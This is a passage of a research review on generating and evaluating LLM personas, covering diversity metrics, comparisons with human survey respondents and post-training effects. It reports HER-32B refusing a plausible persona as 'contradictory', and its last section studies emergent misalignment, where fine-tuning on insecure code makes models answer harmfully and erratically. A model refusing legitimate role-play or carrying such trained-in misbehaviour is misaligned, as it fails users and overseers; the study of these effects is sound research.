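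Their generator is a short program that prompts a language model, Gemma 3 27B. Given a setting and two or three scales, such as trust in institutions and support for radical change, it assigns each persona a position on the scales and writes a full description to match. The same model then plays each persona and answers a questionnaire. Averaging the answers on each scale gives a point $z_i$ for each persona in a space with one dimension per scale. The researchers score the points with six measures.

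| Measure | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the space within a set distance of at least one persona | Higher |
| Convex hull volume | Volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the personas | Higher |
| Minimum pairwise distance | Distance between the two closest personas | Higher |
| Average pairwise distance | Mean distance over all pairs | Higher |
| Dispersion | Radius of the largest empty region | Lower |
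| KL divergence | Difference between the personas' distribution and an even spread | Lower |

They estimate coverage by scattering $M$ = 10,000 random points $u_m$ over the space and counting those that have a persona within a radius $r$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\Big[\min_i \lVert u_m - z_i\rVert \le r\Big]$$

The radius is just large enough for the same number of evenly spread points to cover 99% of the space. It therefore shrinks as the population grows, so coverage can be compared only between populations of the same size. The best generator's coverage fell from 0.82 with 25 personas to 0.59 with 100, even though the 100 personas spread over a larger volume.

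Several measures are needed because a persona collection can easily score well on any one of them without being useful. For example, a few extreme personas produce a large convex hull with nothing in the middle.

Paglieri and colleagues improved the generator with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. They ran it for 500 rounds on questionnaires about settings such as Brooklyn in 2022 and the Greek underworld, and held back ten other questionnaires for testing. The table compares the best result with four alternatives, using 100 personas from each. The last column shows how much of the range of Big Five answers from 1,000 real people the personas covered.

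| Source of the personas | Coverage | Hull volume | Coverage of real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 0.59 | 0.68 | 62.9% |
| Generator rewritten by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 54.1% |
| Generator that invents formative memories | 0.42 | 0.16 | 44.0% |
| Random draw from Nemotron-Personas | 0.31 | 0.08 | 51.5% |
| A name and nothing else | 0.23 | 0.04 | 28.1% |

The evolved generator did best in all three columns, and 98% of its personas stayed within the range of real answers. Real people set aside for comparison reached 91.1% coverage when scored the same way, so the evolved personas still missed about a third of the range that people cover. With 100 personas, the generator rewritten by Claude spread its personas more evenly, as measured by KL score. Nemotron scored low in the first two columns partly because its personas are modern Americans, while the test questionnaires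 include Viking warriors and the Salem witch trials.

A more serious problem with using these results as evidence of persona range is that the evolved descriptions can state the persona's position on the same scale that the questionnaire measures. One character, a former electrician, describes his sense of threat from AI as "sky-high at 0.91", and the questionnaire then measures how threatened he feels. High coverage shows that the model can answer across the whole scale when the descriptions specify the positions. It is weaker evidence about whether the characters differ in ways that the descriptions left open.

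Tests without a questionnaire are more convincing. Paglieri and colleagues had pairs of personas argue after a car crash. Personas from the other methods were polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while the evolved ones ranged from kind to furious. In another test, 25 personas reacted to a relocation service's default plan for moving to London. Of all the problems found by personas from any method, the evolved personas raised 78.9%, compared with 53.5% for Nemotron's and 46.9% for bare names.

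The evolved program also worked with other models, but the results differed. Hull volume for 25 personas was 0.36 with Gemma 3 and 0.61 with Qwen 3.5. The same model writes the persona descriptions and plays them, so the difference could come from either step. To compare checkpoints, an experimenter should have one model write the descriptions and give the same set to every checkpoint.

### Equal weight for every region

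Moon and colleagues tried to spread out the persona descriptions without looking at the answers. One of their methods samples every region of embedding space with equal weight. Without this, a collection would contain many teachers and few lighthouse keepers, because language models normally write personas in those proportions.

The sampler divides the embedding space into 1,024 cells of equal area and keeps one current persona for each occupied cell. At each step, it picks an occupied cell uniformly at random and has the language model propose a new persona. If the proposal falls in the chosen cell, it may replace the current persona there, under an acceptance rule that preserves the model's own distribution within the cell. If it falls in an empty cell, it becomes that cell's first persona. If it falls in another occupied cell, it replaces nothing. Each occupied cell therefore supplies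 the same share of the output, however often the model writes such personas.

A cell has to be found before it can get its share. If $B_j$ is the probability that a fresh proposal falls in cell $j$, and $\omega$ is the share of proposals that are fresh and not edits of an existing persona, then

$$\Pr(\text{cell } j \text{ is still empty after } T \text{ steps}) \le (1-\omega B_j)^T$$

If the model writes a kind of character once in a million attempts and every proposal is fresh, the bound after a million steps is still 37%. The sampler can correct the proportions among personas that a model writes, but it cannot produce any that the model never writes.

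The original pool of 997 personas occupied 62.3% of the cells, and the sampler's pool of 8,553 occupied 96.5%. Much of that gain may come from the larger pool, and Moon and colleagues note that size alone can raise such figures. If 997 points fell at random on 1,024 equal cells, they would occupy about 62% of them, and 8,553 points would occupy nearly all. A fairer test would compare the sampler's pool with 8,553 personas taken straight from Persona Hub.

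The effect on replies was modest. Moon and colleagues chose five personas from each pool and had Gemma 4 suggest unusual uses for seven everyday objects. In the table, spread is the volume that the embedded replies span, and the next column shows the number of different categories of use per valid reply.

| Personas | Spread | Categories | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 0.288 | 98.4% |
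| Random, original pool | 1.54 | 0.331 | 99.3% |
| Most distant, original pool | 1.96 | 0.357 | 98.6% |
| From the sampler's pool | 2.21 | 0.378 | 98.4% |
| Rewritten to be different | 2.53 | 0.431 | 98.5% |
| Gibberish | 3.14 | 0.384 | 69.3% |

The sampler's personas did better than random ones, but their margins of error overlap with those of the most distant personas in the original pool. Choosing carefully from an existing collection may therefore achieve most of what the sampler does, with much less effort.

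The gibberish personas are a control. Moon and colleagues made them by replacing the meaningful words in real descriptions with invented ones, and deleted any invented words from the replies before measuring them. As with Murthy and colleagues' scrambled sentences, meaningless text produced the widest spread in the table, even though Moon and colleagues measured only valid replies.

### What a collection leaves out

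A persona collection written by a language model reproduces that model's patterns. The descriptions in Persona Hub are so regular in form that Kambhatla and colleagues could make coarse personas automatically by keeping only the first clause. They also found that machine-written instructions on behalf of such personas were more repetitive than human-written instructions on all five measures. The compression ratio, which is higher for more repetitive text, was 2.84 and 3.20 for two persona-based sets and 2.58 and 2.47 for two human ones.

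Population statistics only partly solve this. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out that real-world datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct whole people. A census may record a woman's age and job but not her temper or her views on immigration. If a language model fills those gaps, its stereotypes can return through the details it adds.

Occupations and hobbies probably take up too much of Persona Hub. Asking who would read or write a given text tends to produce answers such as "a pediatric nurse", and most of the published examples are of this kind. The 370 million added experts make the imbalance worse. Counting the occupations in the public files would show how large it is. The imbalance matters because a model can adopt a job title just by mentioning the job.

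Hostile and odd characters are probably scarce for a different reason. Paglieri and colleagues found that asking a model for diverse personas produces ones clustered around stereotypes, which they attribute partly to RLHF. The polite drivers in their car-crash test suggest that ordinary descriptions rarely call for an unpleasant character, or that the model softens the ones that do. Non-human characters are probably even rarer, because census data covers only humans and few web pages would lead a model to name a ghost or a talking dog as the likely reader.

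These gaps can hide a difference between checkpoints. Suppose a list has 95 ordinary professionals and 5 hostile characters. One checkpoint adopts all the professionals and none of the hostile characters, and another adopts 90 professionals and all 5 hostile characters. Both have an adoption rate of 95%, but only the second can play a villain. An experimenter can avoid this by including enough hostile, eccentric and non-human characters to report a separate rate for each group.

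## Comparing simulated populations with real survey respondents

However varied a collection of personas is, the population it produces may not resemble real people. Testing this requires asking personas and people the same questions. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a personality test. Their main result, which they call "persona collapse", is that personas with very different descriptions give answers that cluster together.

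### 1,144 personas and 2,058 Americans

Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, political views, hobbies, criminal record and personality traits. They discarded 856 combinations as incomplete or inconsistent, leaving 1,144 personas. In each prompt, they listed the persona's attributes and told the model to answer entirely from that person's perspective.

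Each persona rated the 44 statements in the Big Five Inventory, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", from 1 to 5. It also judged 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale and introduced itself three times.

Only the personality test has human answers for comparison. Xiao and colleagues took the answers to its 44 statements from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), which surveyed a representative sample of 2,058 Americans in four waves.

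They tested ten models, six of them general-purpose assistants and four with further training for role-play. (A later version of the study covers eight.)

### Coverage, clustering and dimension

Each respondent's 44 ratings define a point in 44-dimensional space, so a population is a cloud of points. Xiao and colleagues describe the cloud with three measures.

*Coverage* comes from Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, who devised it for machine-made images. Draw a sphere around each human respondent $x_j$, just large enough to reach the fifth-nearest other respondent. Coverage is the share of the $N$ spheres that contain at least one persona $y_i$:

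$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\min_i \lVert y_i - x_j\rVert \le r_j\Big]$$

where $r_j$ is the radius of the sphere around $x_j$. Suppose 25 people answer two questions from 1 to 5, and each of the 25 possible pairs of answers occurs once. On paper they form a five-by-five grid. Now add five personas who always give the same answer to both questions, so that they lie along the diagonal. They reach 19 of the 25 spheres, a coverage of 0.76, and miss only the six people whose two answers differ by three or more. A single line of personas can therefore score well.

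The *Hopkins statistic* detects clustering. Drop $m$ random points into the smallest box that holds all the personas, and measure the distance $w$ from each point to the nearest persona. Then pick $m$ personas and measure the distance $u$ from each to its nearest fellow persona:

$$H = \frac{\sum w}{\sum w + \sum u}$$

For example, suppose four personas score 1, 1.1, 9 and 9.1 on a single scale, and the random points fall at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The distances from each random point to its nearest persona add up to 7.8, and the distances from each persona to its nearest neighbour add up to 0.4, so $H$ is 7.8 / (7.8 + 0.4), or 0.95. Randomly scattered personas score about 0.5, and evenly spaced ones score less. Because the random points are drawn from a box fitted to the personas, a population squeezed into one corner of the human range can still score 0.5.

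*Local intrinsic dimension* estimates in how many independent directions the answers vary around a given point. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in $d$ dimensions it grows by a factor of $2^d$. The estimate uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{dimension} = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_k}{r_i}\right)^{-1}$$

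For twenty neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, as on a line, the estimate is 1.1. If the distances grow with the square roots of those numbers, as on a surface, the estimate doubles to 2.3. This measure would expose the five personas on the diagonal. Its own weakness is that personas that answer every question at random score very high.

### The best score a simulation could get

In Xiao and colleagues' results, the human respondents have a coverage of 1.00 because the comparison is with themselves. That is not a fair target for 1,144 personas. Naeem and colleagues worked out what to expect when $M$ generated points and $N$ real ones come from the same population:

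$$E[\text{coverage}] = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{N-i}{M+N-i}$$

With 2,058 people and $k=5$, a realistic population of 1,144 personas should have a coverage of 0.89. The expected coverage is 0.66 for 500 personas and 0.97 for 2,058, so coverage should rise considerably as the population grows. The later version of the study reports little gain from adding personas, presumably because most of the new ones fall in neighbourhoods that already contain a persona.

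A narrow population can get a perfect coverage score, and a score near zero can mean too much spread instead of too little. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports a simulation in which the generated points ranged from much less spread out than the real ones to more spread out. Coverage stayed at 1 as the spread setting rose from 0.2 to 1, then fell to 0 once the setting passed 1.

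### No model matches people on every measure

The table shows the personality test results. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the traits in a persona's description and the persona's test scores. The trait gap is explained below.

| Population | Coverage | Hopkins | Dimension | Fidelity | Trait gap ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
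| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 5.4 | 0.95 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 6.5 | 0.95 | 15.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.49 | 0.65 | 6.9 | 0.92 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
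| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, has the highest coverage. Its score of 0.80 is nine tenths of the realistic maximum, so its personas reach most kinds of people. However, they vary in fewer ways than the human respondents do, with a dimension only half as large.

MiniMax-M2-Her has the opposite profile. Its personas are the most varied by dimension and show no clustering, yet they reach only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a rich population in a region far from human behaviour. Noise is a simpler explanation. The personas used nearly the whole scale on each statement, the equivalent of 4.49 equally common answers out of a possible 5 (inverse Simpson index). The participation ratio of their answers was 40.6 out of a possible 44, compared with 11.2 for people. People's answers to related statements are correlated,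 since a talkative person is seldom also quiet. A ratio so close to the maximum means the personas' answers to different statements were almost unrelated, much as if the model had picked numbers at random. The descriptions still had some effect, as the fidelity of 0.41 shows.

A ranking of models by how varied their answers are on one task can be reversed on another. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle rating 84% of the time on the personality test, leaving an average of 1.36 effective answers per statement, but it had 4.27 on the moral dilemmas, the most of any model. Qwen3-4B had 2.98 on the personality test but 1.20 on the moral dilemmas, where all 1,144 personas gave the same answer to 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

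The moral results are hard to interpret for other reasons, though. There are no human answers to compare them with, and the published measures don't separate differences between personas from randomness. The prompt also told the model to judge each dilemma as an "impartial, third-person observer", which is close to telling it to ignore the persona.

The moral answers give little support to Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that variation follows demographic stereotypes. Political views, gender, country and social class together explain between 0.3% and 2.1% of the variance, depending on the model. A regression with that many categories would explain about 1% of the variance in random answers, and the figure is lower than that for seven of the ten models.

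### Fidelity and exaggeration

Seven of the ten models have a fidelity above 0.9, and all seven have a trait gap above 6. The gap is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores of personas assigned a high and a low level of a trait, divided by the spread within each group. It grows when the groups move apart, and also when the members of each group become more alike. For two groups of equal size, the share of the total variance that lies between them is

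$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

This share is 50% at $d=2$, 90% at $d=6$ and 98% at $d=13.7$. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, the word "high" or "low" in the prompt therefore almost entirely determines a persona's score on that trait. Xiao and colleagues think this happens because the safest way to rank every extravert above every introvert is to push the two groups to opposite extremes, so a test of fidelity rewards caricature.

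They call a gap of $d = 6$ far too large because personality researchers already consider 2 very large. That threshold seems too strict for groups defined by the trait itself. If extraversion follows a bell curve, the most and least extraverted fifths of a real population differ by a $d$ of about 6, and the top fifth is a reasonable reading of "high extraversion". A gap of 13.7 is harder to defend, since it matches the difference between the most and least extraverted 2.5%.

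The models with the highest fidelity produce the most collapsed populations when collapse is measured by the trait gap, but not when it is measured by coverage, so the trade-off is also narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Across the ten models, fidelity and coverage tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of about 0.57, and the two least faithful models cover the least. Ten models are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign here that a model must lose coverage to follow its descriptions.

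### Further training for role-play

Three of the models allow a rough comparison of training stages. CoSER-Qwen-32B is fine-tuned on literary characters, and HER-32B adds reinforcement learning to role-play fine-tuning. The last column gives the average share of its five assigned attributes that a persona mentioned when introducing itself.

| Model | Coverage | Dimension | Trait gap ($d$) | Attributes mentioned |
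|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, an ordinary assistant | 0.64 | 5.1 | 13.7 | 69% |
| With role-play fine-tuning | 0.56 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 41% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 0.49 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 65% |

Coverage falls at each step, and in the later version of the study the final figure is even lower, at 0.38. The drop is probably not due to chance, because Qwen3-32B scored between 0.63 and 0.66 whether or not it reasoned before answering, which gives a rough idea of how much the measure varies by chance.

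The other pairs show bigger losses. Role-play fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 0.47 to 0.16, and reinforcement learning lowered MiniMax-M2 from 0.55 to 0.06.

The table shows improvements as well as declines. The trait gap halved, so the personas became less caricatured, and the dimension ended higher than it started. Training on novels may also have moved the personas away from ordinary Americans, because characters in novels differ from them.

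### Attributes that disappear from self-introductions

Xiao and colleagues searched the self-introductions for keywords that matched each persona's assigned attributes. On average, 89% of the texts mentioned the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 60% mentioned political views, 33% age and 25% social class. Class appeared in no more than 42% of any model's introductions.

The order may partly result from the keyword lists. The list for non-binary personas includes "they" and "their", which appear in almost any long text. "Retired" counts as a mention of age, but a description of a childhood in a cold flat above a shop doesn't count as a mention of social class. Real people might not tell a stranger their class either, but there are no human introductions to check this against.

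A persona can also mention all its assigned attributes without having a distinctive voice. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the most attributes, 73% on average, but 29% of its introductions opened with the same heading, "A Proper Introduction". HER-32B's openings varied much more, but it refused some personas outright. It rejected a neurotic, disagreeable accountant with no education on the grounds that the profile contradicted itself, although Xiao and colleagues point out that accountants with those personality traits exist.

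For several models on this task, embeddings of two introductions by the same persona were less similar on average than those of two different personas, which the paper takes as a sign that noise outweighs the persona. With enough samples, the same-persona average cannot be lower, because even a model that ignored its persona completely would produce equal averages. The result probably arose because each persona's three embeddings were averaged before personas were compared, which removes noise and raises the similarity.

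### Personas modelled on real individuals

Xiao and colleagues' personas are invented, so nobody knows how a real person with the same 26 attributes would answer. Other researchers have solved this by describing real survey respondents to a model and comparing its answers with the ones those respondents gave.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 European countries. For each respondent, the model received a description of their background and values and answered 15 questions about their attitudes. These descriptions explained 19% of the variance in the real answers, and the rest came from things about people that the descriptions left out. In the simulated answers, the variance explained by the descriptions equalled 62% of the total human variance with Gemini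 and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

Sampling more answers did not restore the missing individual variation. Repeated answers from one persona varied only 12% as much as human answers did after accounting for what the description could explain. The simulated answers also varied in fewer directions, with a participation ratio of about 5 compared with 9.7 for people. Xiao and colleagues' ratios are similar, at 5.5 for Qwen3-4B and 11.2 for people, despite different questions, models and continents.

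Giving GPT-4.1 more information about each person improved its predictions only slightly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 19 new studies with the Twin-2K-500 respondents, gave the model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, and asked it to predict their answers in the new studies. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. The accuracy score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.748 with all the earlier answers, 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random guesses.

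The extra answers improved the model's ability to tell people apart. The average correlation between a person's answers and the simulated ones rose from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with the full record. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

Peng and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues', since eight of the ten models in *The Chameleon's Limit* had more variance than people on the personality test, by 9% to 49%. The difference probably comes from how directly the prompts covered what was being tested. Xiao and colleagues' descriptions stated the traits that the test measured, and the models exaggerated them. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, such as hiring by algorithm, on which the record gave only indirect evidence, and the models' answers moved closer to a common one. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) also found that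 models varied less than people on Twin-2K-500, where the typical spread of their answers was 0.58 times the human one. On four questions from an American election survey the ratio was 0.99, so models often vary less than people, but not always.

Researchers disagree about which questions suit simulated respondents. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports the best results for questions on which people mostly agree and for respondents whose answers are typical. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models did better with a persona prompt on questions that divide people, and better without one on questions with a consensus. The first result is partly to be expected from any method, because even guessing the most popular answer works best when most people give it. Either way, personas represent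 unusual respondents worst, and a measure of range depends most on those respondents.

### The role of preference training

Xiao and colleagues attribute persona collapse to RLHF, which they say makes every character more like a helpful assistant. Their experiment cannot test this because all ten models had already gone through post-training. The paper leaves base models to future work. Base models are hard to include because they may not answer the question.

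In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) wrote a survey as an interview, let a base model continue it in the participant's voice, and had a judge model sort the free-text answers into the survey's options. They compared three base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions. The personas were members of six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants and people who are very liberal, and the human answers came from the Pew Research Center.

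The base models' answers were closer to the human ones in every comparison. They shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. For example, if 80% of one group and 30% of another supported a tax, the real difference of 50 points would on average become 35 in a base model's answers and 100 in a post-trained model's. The base models also more accurately reproduced which groups resemble each other, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models.

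This is better evidence than Xiao and colleagues' that post-training produces caricature, and it suggests that "collapse" is a misleading word for what happens between groups. The groups moved apart, while the variety within each group shrank, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment with political personas. Post-training could cause both changes by amplifying majorities, as in Slocum and colleagues' formula. Support of 80% in one group would become 100%, and support of 30% in another would become 0%, which doubles the difference without changing how the model understands either group.

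Grief-Albert and colleagues favour another explanation, in which the Assistant persona plays the survey respondent and its own habits narrow the answers. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish this from a general loss of randomness. It also cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because it treats post-training as one step. The two kinds of model also received prompts in different formats.

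### Whether people are the right yardstick

Similarity to real people matters most to a company that wants to replace survey respondents, but it is a poor measure of how many personas a checkpoint can play. Coverage counts only the neighbourhoods of real respondents, so a convincing Lady Macbeth who answers like none of the 2,058 Americans adds nothing to the score. A checkpoint could lose the ability to play any villain, ghost or talking animal without its coverage changing.

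Even for human characters, the reference population has to match the personas. Xiao and colleagues' personas come from six countries, including Nigeria, India and Brazil, and some of them are children. If a model played a Nigerian child perfectly, we would have no reason to expect its answers to resemble those of American survey respondents. The realistic maximum of 0.89 is based on the assumption that personas and respondents come from the same population, so the true maximum for these personas is unknown.

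The people answered as themselves, while the models answered as somebody described in a list. An actor given the same list, with "high extraversion" on it, would probably exaggerate too. Asking people to take the test in character would show how much of the trait gap is specific to language models and how much comes from acting from a description.

Paglieri and colleagues aim for support coverage, which increases when a population includes rare characters but also when it includes nonsensical ones. They separately measure the share of personas whose answers fall within the range of real answers, but this check is useless on its own. Personas with only a name passed it 100% of the time because they all gave unremarkable answers. It would also be the wrong check for fictional characters, since a good villain's answers should sometimes fall outside that range.

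Measuring distinctness doesn't require a human reference. Xiao and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the self-introductions, in features such as length, pronouns and emotional words, came from the persona rather than chance. The share was 51% for Qwen3-4B, 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her. The same calculation would work for personas such as dragons and murderers, although pronouns and word counts capture only a small part of what makes a character distinct.

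## Persona answers after fine-tuning on harmful data

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) compare a model's personas using two numbers. *Susceptibility*, or $S$, is how much the average answers differ between personas. *Robustness*, or $R$, is how steady each persona's answers are when the experimenter repeats a question. A high $S$ can reflect a wide persona range, but Costa and Vicente later found that $S$ can also rise because a model's answers have become cruder.

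### Susceptibility and robustness

Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average rating that persona $p$ gives on question $q$, $\bar\mu_q$ the average over all personas, and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation of the persona's repeated ratings. With a set of personas $P$ and a set of questions $Q$,

$$S=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2} \qquad\qquad R=\frac{1}{\bar\sigma},\quad \bar\sigma=\frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}$$

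The sergeant who rated a statement 5, 3 and 4 has an average of 4, and the art student who rated it 0, 2 and 1 has an average of 1. Each average is 1.5 from the midpoint between them, so $S$ is 1.5. Both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so $R$ is 1. If the sergeant always answered 4 and the student always answered 1, $S$ would still be 1.5 but $R$ would be infinite. If the sergeant gave 5, 0 and 4 and the student 4, 0 and 5, $S$ would be 0 and $R$ would be 0.38.

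Costa and colleagues gave 15 assistants 100 short descriptions from Persona Hub and a 30-item questionnaire on five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Even a short description can change the answers a lot. Averaged over the assistants, the purity score was 4.40 out of 5 for someone who insists on celebrating Christmas only in December, 1.02 for a sceptical statistician and 1.95 without a persona.

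The table gives one or two models from each family.

| Model | $R$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 |

Robustness varies by a factor of 33. About three in every hundred sets of ten answers would contain a single rating off by one at Claude Sonnet 4.5's level, compared with nearly every set at DeepSeek V3's. These figures apply only at the temperature of 0.1 that Costa and colleagues used, because $R$ grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. $S$ changes much less with temperature.

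Model family accounts for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness, $R$. Susceptibility, $S$, varies by a factor of only 1.6. Family accounts for 54% of its variance, which could be chance with only 15 models. Costa and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly determines robustness and pretraining mostly determines susceptibility. The claim about robustness is plausible, but models from one developer usually share much of their pretraining too, so that could also explain the family differences. All 15 models had been post-trained, so there was no base model to compare them with. Susceptibility may be similar across models partly because they all received the same 100 descriptions.

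$S$ also has no natural target. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models answered as 30 real survey respondents. On the statement "I don't like changes", rated from 1 to 5, the real respondents' answers had a standard deviation of 0.83. The simulated respondents' averages were less spread out than that in 29 of the models, with a mean standard deviation of 0.55. So some increase in $S$ might make the personas of most ordinary assistants more realistic.

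### Training on insecure code

*Emergent misalignment* is the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model fine-tuned only to write code with security holes may start giving harmful answers to questions that aren't about programming.

Costa and Vicente studied how fine-tuning on harmful data affects the other personas a model can play. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5, each in three versions: the original assistant, a copy fine-tuned on insecure code, and a copy fine-tuned on secure code as a benign control. Each version played the same 100 personas and answered the same moral questionnaire as each one, producing about 360,000 ratings in total.

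Training on insecure code raised $S$ by 70% on average and lowered $R$ by 75%. But the benign control also lowered $R$, by 60%. If every model had changed by the average amount, the spread of repeated answers would have grown to four times its original size after harmful training and two and a half times after benign training. So at least half of the loss of steadiness seems to come from fine-tuning on code, whether or not the code is harmful.

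The change in how the models used the rating scale is more striking. The original GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 19% of the time, and the version trained on insecure code did so 73% of the time. Ratings chosen at random would be extreme 33% of the time. People do not usually give extreme ratings as often as the fine-tuned model did, either. On a different questionnaire, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports extreme ratings in 27% of human answers and 2.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's.

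Costa and Vicente found the same polarization and loss of consistency with the Big Five Inventory, so the effect is not limited to moral questions. They also found the effect after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. The sizes of the effects are not comparable across datasets, because these runs used a twentieth of the learning rate used for the Qwen models trained on code, and only the medical data had a benign counterpart.

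A badly damaged model might give extreme and erratic ratings because it no longer understands the question. To check this, Costa and Vicente repeatedly gave the models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a simple task of looking something up as instructed. The results are evidence against a uniform loss of ability. GPT-4o also scored the coherence of the models' open-ended answers from 0 to 100, using 30 replies to each of eight questions, and these results were less reassuring.

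| Model | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence because it stayed coherent while its ratings moved to the extremes. Qwen3-235B's results are much harder to interpret because harmless training reduced its coherence more than harmful training did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reports lower coherence in every fine-tuned model, so this is a common side effect of fine-tuning.

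An earlier version of the study included DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Qwen3.5 and reported an average rise in $S$ of 55%. Costa and Vicente later excluded DeepSeek because both fine-tuned copies answered most ordinary questions with code. That is a good reason, but they dropped the model after seeing its results, and its $S$ had barely changed (0.79 originally, 0.84 after secure code and 0.88 after insecure code). The earlier version also reported an average fall in $R$ of 65% and an average rise in $1/R$ of 304%. If $R$ had fallen by 65% in all four models, $1/R$ would have risen by only 186%, so $R$ must have fallen far more in some models than in others.

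### A higher score from cruder answers

An invented example shows how $S$ can rise while opinions become less varied. Four personas rate one statement from 0 to 5, before and after fine-tuning.

| | Nurse | Farmer | Priest | Student | $S$ | Mean pairwise distance | Different ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.12 | 1.67 | 4 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 2 |

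Susceptibility more than doubles and the mean distance between personas exactly doubles, but the nurse and the farmer now give the same answer, as do the priest and the student. The value of 2.5 is the highest $S$ can reach on this scale, so a model that split everybody into two equal camps, one fully for and one fully against, would get the best possible score. The exaggerated trait gaps in simulated populations are similar.

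All-or-nothing answers can lower $R$ too. Suppose a persona with a moderate view used to answer 3 every time. If the model can now only agree or disagree completely, it might answer 5 six times and 0 four times. The average is still 3, but the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 2.6. The rise in $S$ and the fall in $R$ could both be effects of the same polarization, so counting them as independent evidence would be a mistake.

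Erratic answers alone do not explain the rise in $S$. Averaging ten ratings leaves some random error, which makes personas look further apart than they are. But for a model that starts with GPT-4o's values and loses 75% of its robustness, this error could raise $S$ by at most about 8%.

Polarization can also push $S$ down. If a share $f$ of the personas answers 5 and the rest answer 0, then

$$S = 5\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

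This is 2.5 when the personas split evenly, 1.5 when nine in ten answer 5, and 0 when they all do. Something like this may have happened to DeepSeek-V3.1, which gave a rating of 5 75% of the time after training on insecure code, up from 32%. Costa and Vicente warn that $S$ is informative only while the answers vary. An experimenter who reports $S$ should also report how often the model uses each point on the scale.

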